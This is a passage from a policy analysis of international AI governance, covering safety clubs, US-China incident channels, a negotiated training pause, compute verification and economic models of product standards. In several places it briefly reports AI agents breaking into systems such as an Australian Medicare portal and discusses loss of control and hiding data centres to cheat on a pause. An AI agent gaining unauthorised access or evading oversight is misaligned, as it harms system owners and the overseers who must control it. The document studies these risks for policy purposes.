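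The EU can already make such demands alone through the AI Act. A wider group would give smaller countries the same leverage and developers one test instead of several. But it would need the EU, by far the largest market among the likely members. No official EU representative took part in the Paris talks, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

The threat to shut out a developer also has to be believable. A company might refuse the test if it suspects that members would never cut their own hospitals and banks off from its model. Members would be in a stronger position if they had an acceptable substitute, which is one argument for middle-power coalitions that build AI as well as regulate it. The Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit, promotes a plan for "mid-sized economies" to cooperate on advanced AI in *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological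 sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025). The plan, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-wrote, warns that countries that can neither build frontier models nor get the hardware for them must choose between dependence and weakness.

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, made a more commercial version of the argument at the G7. He said the group should aim to produce the second most capable AI as well as the most capable, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). Gomez has an obvious interest in this, and the Canadian government has since announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere. But a substitute only has to be good enough for members to manage without the best American model for a few months while its developer reconsiders.

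Some middle powers also have influence over hardware. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese and South Korean companies supply other essential materials and parts. The Netherlands could in principle do more to slow a reckless developer than the other five initial Paris countries together, but ASML relies on American components, and the Dutch government would risk American retaliation if it used this power against American companies.

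The US government could also ask American companies to hold back new models, as it did in September over Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably comply, regardless of what they promised in Paris.

Without the two leading powers, a club could make models safer for its own citizens, learn of incidents sooner and require developers to disclose more. It could also make sales conditional on how a developer supervises agents during internal research, where several of this summer's break-ins began. But it could not stop a developer willing to give up the members' markets, or a government-run project that sold nothing. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, seems to accept these limits. Speaking beside Macron, he said that the United States, China, France and Canada must join forces on regulation, according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe,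 effective' tech*.

### Whether one club produces another

A club built around the United States would cover many of the leading developers and have much more to offer its members. It might also push excluded countries to build their own technology or turn to another powerful country for it. The June restrictions had some of this effect even on allies. Macron praised the Americans for recognising that frontier models could be dangerous, but he called their response "strictly nationalist" and said France would invest more in its own AI industry. Anthropic restored foreign access within weeks, but governments had seen that it could be cut off.

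In the earlier example, staying out of a club of six costs a country $9 million in tariffs and joining costs it $8 million, so it joins. If a rival club offers it $3 million worth of cheap chips without a testing rule, staying out costs only $6 million, so it stays out. Each club could respond by raising its penalties or relaxing its rules, and relaxing the rules is cheaper. Two clubs competing for members might therefore both adopt weaker safety standards than either would have chosen alone.

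China's proposed organisation could become the rival. The Chinese premier, Li Qiang, announced WAICO in July 2025, with headquarters planned in Shanghai and a programme focused on spreading AI to poorer countries. Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, scored 15 AI agreements and institutions on the themes in their founding texts:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

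Each theme counts for 0, 0.5 or 1 point. WAICO scored +2.0, the G7's code of conduct −1.5 and the EU's AI Act −2.0. Guey and colleagues interpret this as the start of a second pole in AI governance, and cite research on states that build new institutions because they dislike the rules of existing ones.

The scores compare a launch announcement with finished laws, which tend to cover safety in much more detail because they have to regulate something. A founding statement is also weak evidence of how an organisation will behave. WAICO scored one out of five on a separate scale of whether a body has a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. So far it competes with Western institutions mainly through what it proposes to provide. If it began to give members chips, models or training that others could not get, countries would lose something by staying out, and it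 would be a club even without entry requirements.

Many governments would rather not choose between the United States and China. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) describes how ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, works with the United States on technical standards, with China on its governance initiative and with India on infrastructure and skills. Turbov's project analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and found that the bodies pursue similar priorities, such as accountability and data protection, through different mechanisms. On this view, the focus on American and Chinese rivalry leads people to overlook a good deal of cooperation that depends on neither country.

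The documents are evidence of what governments write, but weaker evidence of what they enforce, and governments can use the same words for different aims. ASEAN's approach works partly because nobody has forced its members to choose between the United States and China. Singapore and Malaysia can attend everyone's meetings as long as the meetings only produce principles. This would be harder if access to American chips depended on refusing Chinese models, or the other way round. A safety club could reduce this risk by setting conditions on how a country supervises AI, but not on which other groupings it joins.

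### Pledges without teeth

Critics of this year's declarations mostly agree with their content. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for technology law at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that the Paris Call contained what was needed, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, welcomed the leaders' appeals at the UN in September but wanted practical solutions (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*).

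Matthias Spielkamp, the head of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argued that governments were losing control of companies, not of a technology, and that companies would carry on unhindered during the years it takes to negotiate a global agreement. Spielkamp said the EU and the United States could instead enforce European law and existing laws against hacking, and make developers liable. Spielkamp thinks the prospect of prison for executives, or fines in the billions, would quickly end irresponsible behaviour (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

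This is a fair criticism of the September appeal, since its signatories included the president of the European Commission, which enforces much of the AI Act. It applies less to countries such as Norway or Kenya, which cannot prosecute an American company as easily as the United States can. Governments can also sign declarations and enforce laws at the same time. It is more useful to ask whether a pledge leads to anything a government can later enforce.

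The G7's code of conduct has a slightly discouraging record. Officials updated its reporting framework in May 2026, but the leaders' texts from Évian a month later did not mention it, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A pledge with no deadline or penalty depends on each new host caring about it. Britain may help, since it holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to put AI at the forefront. But Britain attended the Paris talks and was not on the initial list of signatories.

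The United States had some involvement in the Paris talks through its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more cooperation on assessing risks but stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways. Governments with these reservations can attend and exchange information only because the Paris Call requires so little of them. A club that penalized countries for staying out would get firmer commitments from a smaller group at first, and its members would have to accept the disadvantages of excluding some of the current participants.

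The promise on liability may be the easiest one to turn into law without waiting for other countries. Canada and France, for example, could each let their citizens sue a developer for large-scale damage that began abroad, and agree to enforce each other's judgments. A developer with offices or customers in either country could then have to pay damages for an agent it had supervised badly in California, though a developer with no assets in either country could ignore the judgment.

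## Matched commitments between rival powers

The United States and China are each unlikely to join a club whose rules the other's allies wrote. Matched commitments suit rivals better. Each rival binds itself, through its own law or a public promise, on condition that the other does the same. The two check each other's compliance without a common authority over them.

Suppose the United States and China agree that every developer must test whether its frontier models can help people make biological weapons. They settle the wording and a starting date, then Congress passes a law and Chinese regulators issue a matching rule. Each government gives the other a list of the models its developers have tested, and uses its intelligence services to look for models missing from the other's list. If American officials find that a Chinese laboratory skipped the test, they can't take the case to a court,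 but they can ask Beijing for an explanation and suspend the American law if the answer is poor.

The threat to suspend the test is weak here, because doing so would expose Americans to the danger the test guards against. A country that would keep a rule anyway doesn't need a rival to match it. Matching matters most when neither country would accept a rule alone because it would lose ground to the other. A limit on training more capable models is the clearest example.

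Matching also means that both sides give up the same thing, and either can take it back if the other cheats. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues against an unequal "chips for safety" trade, in which the United States would ease export controls in return for Chinese promises on AI safety. Under this trade, China could break its promises and keep the chips.

### A pause without a world regulator

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a limit on AI training. According to Barnett's summary in *The Closing Window* (2026), states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute and move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would track newly made chips to ensure they went only to those centres. They would also restrict research that could make the limit useless, such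 as work on getting the same capability from less compute. People could keep using existing models.

Each state would impose these limits at home, and international monitoring would assure its rivals that it had done so. Much of the plan therefore consists of matched commitments. Some of it goes further, since a joint organisation would probably have to run the inspections. According to Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Scher and colleagues also want a globally monitored AI project before states lift the limits. But governments could adopt the pause without first creating a world regulator, and matched commitments are one way they could hold each other to it.

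A conditional AI safety treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025, would at first let developers train above a compute threshold under strict oversight, including audits of their models and security. A network of national AI institutes could halt development if the risks became unacceptable. The institutes' present network only shares methods and tests, so this power would bring the treaty much closer to an international authority.

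### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In 2026 the two governments announced three much more modest arrangements, two from Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September and one from a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| Arrangement | What the governments announced | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | A direct line for AI incidents | When it opens, which incidents count and what each side must disclose |
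| AI dialogue | Talks on risks and benefits, with a round in November | What the talks should produce |
| Human control of military AI | Humans stay involved in military decisions that use AI | What counts as a "major" operation, how much involvement is enough and who checks |

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' September statements, which match closely except that the American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither government promised to limit anything. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House gave no starting date for the dialogue channel. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent later said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before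 release, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). It is not clear whether the November round took place.

The first official dialogue on AI between the United States and China, in Geneva in 2024, made no meaningful progress. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy officials who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, has noted that China had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the renewed talks, so American ideas shaped many of the proposed topics.

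In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing forum with regular meetings and a narrow scope, modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the US and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. That forum has lasted, but China cancelled its meetings in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. An AI forum could similarly stop during a crisis, when the two sides would need it most. In September the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to the Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

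The statement on military decisions comes closest to a matched commitment, since each side accepts a restriction on itself. But The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* shows that Bessent described it in two ways in a single interview. He said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that fired on a single lorry without human approval would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Both versions might allow an officer to approve fifty AI-chosen targets in one minute.

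Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. Even if the text were precise, a rival could rarely observe whether a person had made a decision. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden made a narrower statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries have strong reasons to do this anyway, so the promise is believable but changes little.

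The two countries kept competing throughout. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and two Chinese ministries objected. But Xi told Trump that their countries should strengthen communication on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

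### Governments cannot report what they don't know

Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that an incident channel will carry little information until companies have to report incidents at home. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills that would require this have stalled in Congress. The White House accord does not require reports to regulators or set deadlines for them. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force, is designing reporting arrangements but cannot enforce them.

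China has a different problem, in their view. Its government has broad power over technology companies, and its internet regulator recently required safety tests and safeguards against loss of control. But several agencies share this authority, and some lack technical staff. Many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's newest models or internal records.

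In the Australian Medicare case, OpenAI itself did not learn of the June break-in until August. If the portal had been Chinese, American officials might have had nothing to report through the channel for most of the summer.

The two governments would also have to agree on which incidents to report. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare break-in would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

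Lee and Hedlin's objection is slightly too strong. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva security policy centre GCSP, notes that California and New York have reporting laws and that Chinese frameworks require companies to report serious incidents quickly. But American reports go to state officials, who would have to pass them to Washington before anyone could use the channel.

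Each government can fix its own reporting system without waiting for a treaty. Reporting laws would suit a matched commitment because they are public, so each side could easily see whether the other had passed one, though not how well it was enforcing it. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel" and describes it as modest but vital.

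### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled a much more ambitious commitment, in which two rivals stop improving their frontier models. One country leads and the other is six months behind. The countries are generic, but the gap is close to an estimate cited by Finke that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

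The model begins with a leader that pauses alone. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's, which Gan calls diffusion. At first diffusion provides 81% of its progress. But each month diffusion closes only a fixed share of the remaining gap, so the follower has less to learn as it gets closer, and its own slower research must cover the last stretch. If its own research runs at a constant speed, the time it needs to catch up is:

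T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Here G is the gap when the leader stops, δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and a is the follower's monthly progress from its own research. If diffusion provides four-fifths of the follower's initial speed, δG/a is 4, and catching up takes about twice as long as the original lead. A leader six months ahead can therefore pause for about 12 months before the follower catches up, compared with six months without diffusion.

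If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating in the second year has more compute than one that cheats from the first day, so it catches up faster and leaves the leader less time to notice and respond.

Gan then asks whether each country would rather cooperate. Each receives a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully receives 3.2, and the one left waiting receives 0.6. The payoffs combine the chance of surviving a catastrophe, the share of control over the technology and the cost of development. If the leader catches the cheat in time, it restarts its own programme, and both countries race and receive 1.0 each.

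Cheating therefore yields 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if it fails. With a 32% chance of being caught, a country that cheats can expect 2.5 on average, the same as an honest country, so inspectors can remove the incentive to cheat without being nearly certain of detecting it. But they must work harder to reach 32% when they have less time. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing and will reject monitoring if the burden exceeds that gain.

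| Month when cheating starts | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Would both pay it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, voluntary cooperation no longer works in this example, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed. Different terms change the date:

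| Terms of a 36-month pause | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|
| Base example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much, without the matched safety research | 31.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart after finding a cheat | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never |

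Matched safety research makes the pause safer, so each country has more to lose by ending it. To get the date of 25.5 months, Gan assumes that this research cuts the risk of catastrophe during cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. Halving the monitoring cost keeps the agreement going for almost the whole pause, because after month 31.8 a country that cheated could not catch up before the scheduled restart.

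Gan chose the payoffs behind these dates and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so the dates are not forecasts. The benefit of cheating is also doubtful, since the follower in the base example would overtake the paused leader but still reach the most advanced level of AI after the leader does. Gan has to assume that a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

The results also depend on how dangerous AI is. In the main scenario, one country developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan's payoffs assume milder risks, and with the main scenario's risks, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, so the follower can cheat without retaliation. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, a pause is worth less to both countries, and cooperation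 lasts only until month 0.1.

The finding that response time shrinks is more reliable than any specific date, because it follows from growth in compute. Shrinking response time is a serious problem for proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which calls for a five-year US-China pause from 2035. It also suggests that an agreement should limit the growth of compute as well as its use. The proposal by Scher and colleagues includes a cap on chip production, which would slow the loss of response time.

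### Which checks work now

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the verification methods in eight proposals. It divides verification into monitoring known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden data centres.

Some researchers think monitoring known data centres is feasible now. Inspectors can stay on site, cameras can watch the equipment, and meters can record electricity use and network traffic. If doubts remain, the operator can cut the power while inspectors confirm that the chips are off. Methods that let chips report their own work, or let inspectors confirm a training run without seeing its details, would make monitoring cheaper and less intrusive, but they need more development.

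New chips are also fairly easy to track because so few companies make them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and ASML makes the machines that print the circuits. Barnett agrees that governments could track new chips much more easily than those already sold.

The main weakness of matched commitments is that data centres can be hidden. Satellites can reliably spot a site with about 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, because its cooling equipment is unusually large for its size. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Records also help, and the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. But Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million might remain unaccounted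 for, and they cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 100,000 chips. Their estimate of what satellites can spot rests on one open study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

A higher limit on training compute is much easier to verify, but it allows developers to train far more powerful models. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. A thousand hidden chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without interruption, would pass that limit in about 12 days. Two other proposals set the limit at 10^27 operations, which 10,000 such chips would need more than three years to reach. Even a strict limit weakens over time, because the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to estimates that Barnett cites.

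Governments may also object to inspections. Barnett expects some to keep chips in military data centres and refuse to let rivals in. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Gan cites, find that arms control agreements are rare partly because the openness needed to prove compliance can also expose a country's weaknesses. Gan's model includes only the resources that monitoring uses, and Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether the methods are technically feasible, so both analyses probably understate this difficulty.

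A government that deletes a dangerous model has almost no way to prove that no copy survives, since the weights of a leading open model take up only about a terabyte. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett therefore argues that states should agree on limits before anyone trains such a model.

### How a country leaves

An agreement between rivals also needs terms for ending it. Finke examined treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none with conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most do have terms for a country that wants to leave early. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, for example, let either side withdraw if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. The United States withdrew under this clause in 2002, citing the threat of missile attacks by terrorists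 and hostile states.

An exit clause makes it easier for a cautious government to sign a treaty but gives its rival less assurance. A government may also stop participating without using the clause. The now-expired New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed withdrawal on three months' notice, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 without withdrawing.

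Finke recommends a five-year term for an AI agreement that limits training compute. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the signatories could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

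Finke chose a four-month notice period because developers have built a frontier data centre in about that time. If a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to compete, members could withdraw and resume development before it finished building. Notice also gives the members who stay more time to respond. In Gan's base example, a follower that cheats after 24 months can overtake the leader in 5.7 months, perhaps without anyone noticing. If it instead gives notice at 24 months and keeps to the limit during the notice period, its growing compute cuts the catch-up time to about five months, but the leader still has almost nine months in total to respond.

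If the agreement has a fixed end date, developers that expect it to lapse have an incentive to buy chips, build data centres and plan their next training runs during its final year. Finke suggests that the limits might have to cover these preparations too, which would make the limits harder to enforce.

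## Which arrangement suits which risk

Different AI risks call for different forms of cooperation. Few governments would negotiate a pause with a rival to stop hiring software from discriminating, and accepting one another's certificates would do little to stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. Daniel Mügge, a political scientist, pointed out in 2021 that Europe depends on other countries' rules much more for some uses of AI than for others. The EU can write and test safety standards for self-driving cars on its own, but it can do very little alone about the spread of automated weapons. CV-sorting software falls in between, because a European employer might switch to a service based in the United States. Mügge wanted the EU to choose its form of cooperation for each use of AI separately.

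The choice depends largely on who is harmed when a rule is too weak and whose efforts prevent that harm. Economists have studied both questions, but mostly for traded goods, defence and public health.

### Too strict or too lax

*A Comparative Institutional Analysis of Agreements on Product Standards* (Costinot, 2008) uses a model of two identical countries to compare mutual recognition with national treatment, under which a government applies its own rules to foreign and domestic products alike.

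Each country has one firm, and both firms sell the same product in both countries. The product comes in a clean version and a dirty version, which is cheaper to make but harms people in the country where customers use it. Buyers ignore this harm because a single purchase barely adds to it, so firms make the dirty version unless a government forbids it. Costinot also assumes that governments can't agree in advance on a standard for every product, so they have to commit to one general principle.

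If the most any buyer would pay for the product is $100, and the clean version costs $20 more to make, Costinot's formulas give the level of harm at which governments start to require the clean version.

| Who sets the standard | Governments require the clean version once harm per unit exceeds |
|---|---|
| Both governments together, for their joint benefit | $24 |
| Each government for its own market (national treatment) | $18 |
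| Each government for its own firm (mutual recognition) | $54 |

The ideal threshold is a little above $20 because two firms with no other competitors already sell less than would be best for everyone, and the more expensive version reduces sales further. Under national treatment, governments act too early. With one firm in Canada and one in Japan, for example, part of the cost of a Canadian rule falls on the Japanese firm, whose profits Canadian ministers don't count. Governments act too late under mutual recognition, where Canada's rule covers its own firm's sales in both countries. A strict rule would reduce that firm's exports, while the benefits of cleaner exports would go to people in Japan.

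Mutual recognition works better when the harm is between $18 and $24 per unit, and national treatment works better when it is between $24 and $54. Outside these ranges, the two arrangements give the same result. Costinot concludes that national treatment is preferable when countries trade a lot of goods that seriously harm people other than the buyer, and mutual recognition when such harms are small.

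The finding that national treatment is too strict holds for many kinds of market, but the finding that recognition is too lax is less robust because it depends on governments putting their firms' profits ahead of their consumers' interests. That second finding is weaker if firms compete mainly on price and stronger if politicians favour their own industry, as governments that want a national AI champion probably would. High fixed costs favour recognition, because under national treatment a government can use an expensive standard to keep a foreign firm out altogether. This may matter for AI because frontier models are very expensive to train.

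Two of Costinot's extensions also apply to AI. First, recognition can be too lax even when only the buyers suffer, if they can't tell a safe product from an unsafe one. A hospital that buys tumour-detection software is in this position unless it runs its own trial. Second, under national treatment, each government ignores the harm that sales in its own market do abroad. This loosens its rules, which may partly correct their tendency to be too strict. Costinot gives only the intuition for this and doesn't work out the size of the effect.

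Agreements also affect countries that don't join them. *Agreements on product standards in a three-country model of international oligopoly* (Yanase, Kurata and Lin, 2024) adds a third country to the model. The two members again prefer recognition when harms are small and national treatment when they are large, but the outsider never prefers that the members choose recognition. A two-country agreement expands to include the third country only for a limited range of harms.

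### When countries want different products

*The “New” Economics of Trade Agreements* (Grossman, McCalman and Staiger, 2021) is more favourable to recognition, at least for products that harm nobody but the buyer. In its model, consumers in the two countries have different tastes. For example, Japanese users might want a more formal chatbot than Canadians do. Developers can offer a different version in each country, but their design costs rise the more the versions differ.

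If a chatbot affects only the person who uses it, unregulated developers choose the designs that are best for the world. Governments still have a reason to interfere. Canada, for example, could drive some Japanese firms out of business by imposing awkward rules on imports. Canadian firms would replace them, and Canadians would save on shipping costs. National treatment, which requires the same rules for imports and domestic products, doesn't solve this, because Canada has no reason to approve the version that would suit Japanese exporters best.

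Recognizing each other's approvals solves the problem if each government can approve several versions. Japan would approve one design for sale at home and another for export, and Canada would have to accept the export design. If each government could approve only one version, recognition would fail, because there would be only two designs and the best outcome needs four, one for each country's home sales and one for each country's exports.

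The chatbot's design might also affect people who don't use it, for example if one version readily writes convincing abuse. Under recognition, Japan could then approve a slightly laxer version for export, which would help Japanese firms but harm Canadians. To prevent this, the two governments would have to negotiate the standard itself. Even then, Grossman and colleagues find that the best standards would differ between countries and be somewhat more lenient for imports.

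| | Costinot | Grossman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Two, identical | Two, with different tastes |
| Firms | One per country, making a profit | Many, with new ones entering until profits disappear |
| Why governments distort their rules | To shift profits to their own firm | To attract firms, which saves their consumers shipping costs |
| What a standard costs | The clean version costs more for every unit | Firms pay more for design when their versions differ more |
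| Where the harm falls | Where customers use the product | Where customers use the product |
| Recognition works | When harm to others is small | When there is no harm to others and governments can approve several versions |

The model assumes shipping costs, which fits AI poorly because a developer can deliver a chatbot abroad for almost nothing. Governments have other reasons to attract developers, such as jobs and tax revenue. The advice that Grossman and colleagues draw from the model still seems sensible for AI. They recommend that countries negotiate directly over standards only where the harm to others is severe, recognise each other's standards for everything else, and allow a country to refuse a product if it can prove such harm.

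Both models describe harm that grows with sales, such as pollution. But an AI agent can break into a foreign computer before its developer has sold anything, and a stolen model can spread without being sold. Both models also assume that regulators always enforce their rules, so neither covers what happens when an inspector misses a violation.

### The weakest, the sum and the best

In economics, a public good is something that everyone can enjoy and that one person's use doesn't diminish, such as clean air. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) applies this idea to AI safety. A company pays the full cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit, so it is likely to do too little. Countries may also hold back and rely on the efforts of others.

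How much this matters depends on how everyone's efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had usually added contributions together, although in some cases the smallest or the largest contribution decides the outcome. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates all three cases with a city under attack. If everyone works on one wall, its strength depends on the sum of their work. If the wall is uneven, the lowest stretch decides whether the city falls, and if there are several walls, only the highest one matters.

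Eradicating polio depends on the country that does the least to stop it, because the disease can survive in just one (Barrett, *Why Cooperate?*, 2007, reviewed in Anomaly 2009). Biological misuse of AI looks similar. If nine countries forbid developers to publish the weights of a model that could help make a pathogen and a tenth allows it, a developer in the tenth can publish them for people in all ten to download.

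Slowing climate change depends mostly on countries' combined efforts, and Anomaly notes that Monaco's emissions hardly matter. The closest match in AI is defence against cyber misuse. Each country that finds and fixes flaws in widely used software leaves attackers with fewer openings everywhere, even if some countries contribute nothing. Climate change also shows how hard such efforts are to organise. The Kyoto Protocol limited emissions from only 38 wealthy countries, and the others could benefit without contributing. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, countries that didn't cooperate on protecting the ozone layer faced trade sanctions. Anomaly adds that the chemicals it restricted had fairly cheap substitutes, while fossil fuels did not.

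Deflecting an asteroid depends on the single best effort, since one country with a suitable missile could save everyone. Loss of control of AI is a similar risk. Researchers need a reliable way to keep a highly capable agent within its instructions, and if one laboratory found and published a method, every developer could use it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes a joint Safety Project that would pool researchers, compute and access to models for this purpose. Its results would be public, but member states could jointly own commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply, which would give countries a reason to join.

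A safety method may need to be found only once, but several independent attempts make success more likely. If five groups each have an independent 20% chance of finding a method, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67%. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that safety methods may require advanced capabilities or help produce them, so a government that found one might hesitate to share it.

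In theory, countries should be least tempted to rely on others when the result depends on the weakest member's effort, because a member that does less also lowers the result for itself. When the result depends on the single best effort, each country can wait for another to make it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found this pattern when participants contributed in turn. This is encouraging, but people in an experiment may be a poor guide to governments, particularly those that disagree about how serious a danger is.

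That disagreement matters because, in Varian's model, the member with the smallest benefit relative to its cost sets the level of effort for everyone when the outcome depends on the weakest member. Nobody gains by doing more than that member will match. If members' costs differ, a larger group is also less reliable, since it is more likely to include one with very high costs. Varian finds that making parties pay for any harm they cause isn't enough in this case, and that courts also have to set a level of care and make those who fall short pay. If Canada and France let their citizens sue foreign developers, judges could take that level from a common minimum rule.

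### Ten countries and one bad release

An invented example shows how much the least careful regulators can matter. Ten countries each have one AI developer and one regulator that checks it. In eight countries, the regulator has a 0.1% chance each year of letting through a release that harms the whole world. In the other two, the chance is 2%. Assume that the failures are independent, so a mistake in one country makes a mistake elsewhere neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one harmful release in a year is:

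1 − (0.999⁸ × 0.98²) = 4.7%

The same calculation gives the chance under other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Yearly failure rate, eight careful regulators | Yearly failure rate, two lax regulators | Chance of at least one harmful release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate national rules | 0.1% | 2% | 4.7% |
| The eight become perfect | 0% | 2% | 4.0% |
| Common minimum for everyone | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
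| Uniform compromise | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Uniform strict rule | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Mutual recognition, and every developer moves to a lax regulator | No developers left | 2% | 18.3% |
| The same, with the common minimum | No developers left | 0.5% | 4.9% |

Making the eight careful regulators perfect would hardly help, because the two lax ones account for five-sixths of the expected failures. Even with the strictest rules, a club of the eight could not get the chance of a failure below 4.0% unless it changed what happened in the other two countries.

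The common minimum does slightly better than the uniform compromise because the careful regulators keep their own standard under it, whereas the compromise doubles their failure rate. This outweighs the compromise's stricter demands on the lax regulators. If the minimum were set at 0.2% and the eight careful regulators stayed at 0.1%, the chance would fall to 1.2%.

Recognition is dangerous here because a developer approved by the laxest regulator can sell everywhere. The developers probably wouldn't all move, but even if only two of the eight did, the chance would rise from 4.7% to 8.3%. Even with the minimum of 0.5%, the countries would be slightly worse off than with no agreement if all the developers moved. To bring the chance down to 1.8%, they would need a minimum of about 0.18%.

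This depends on the lax regulators keeping to the minimum. If one of them ignored it, the chance of a harmful release would be 3.3% instead of 1.8%. Suppose a harmful release would cost each country $1 billion. A lax regulator that cut its failure rate from 2% to 0.5% would save each of the ten countries an average of $15 million a year. If the extra staff and tests cost $50 million, its country wouldn't pay for them alone. The other nine could cover the missing $35 million for about $4 million each, which is less than they would save. As Anomaly explains, goods that depend on the weakest member give every country a reason to help the others develop. But payments could also reward a government for staying lax, so the nine might prefer to threaten it with a loss of more than $35 million in trade.

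Real failures would not be independent, since regulators may rely on the same tests and developers may copy each other's methods. Suppose the failures were completely linked, so that whenever a careful regulator missed something, the lax ones did too. The chance of at least one harmful release in a year would then be 2%, and improving the eight careful regulators would not lower it. There would still be about one harmful release every 21 years on average, but several would sometimes happen at once.

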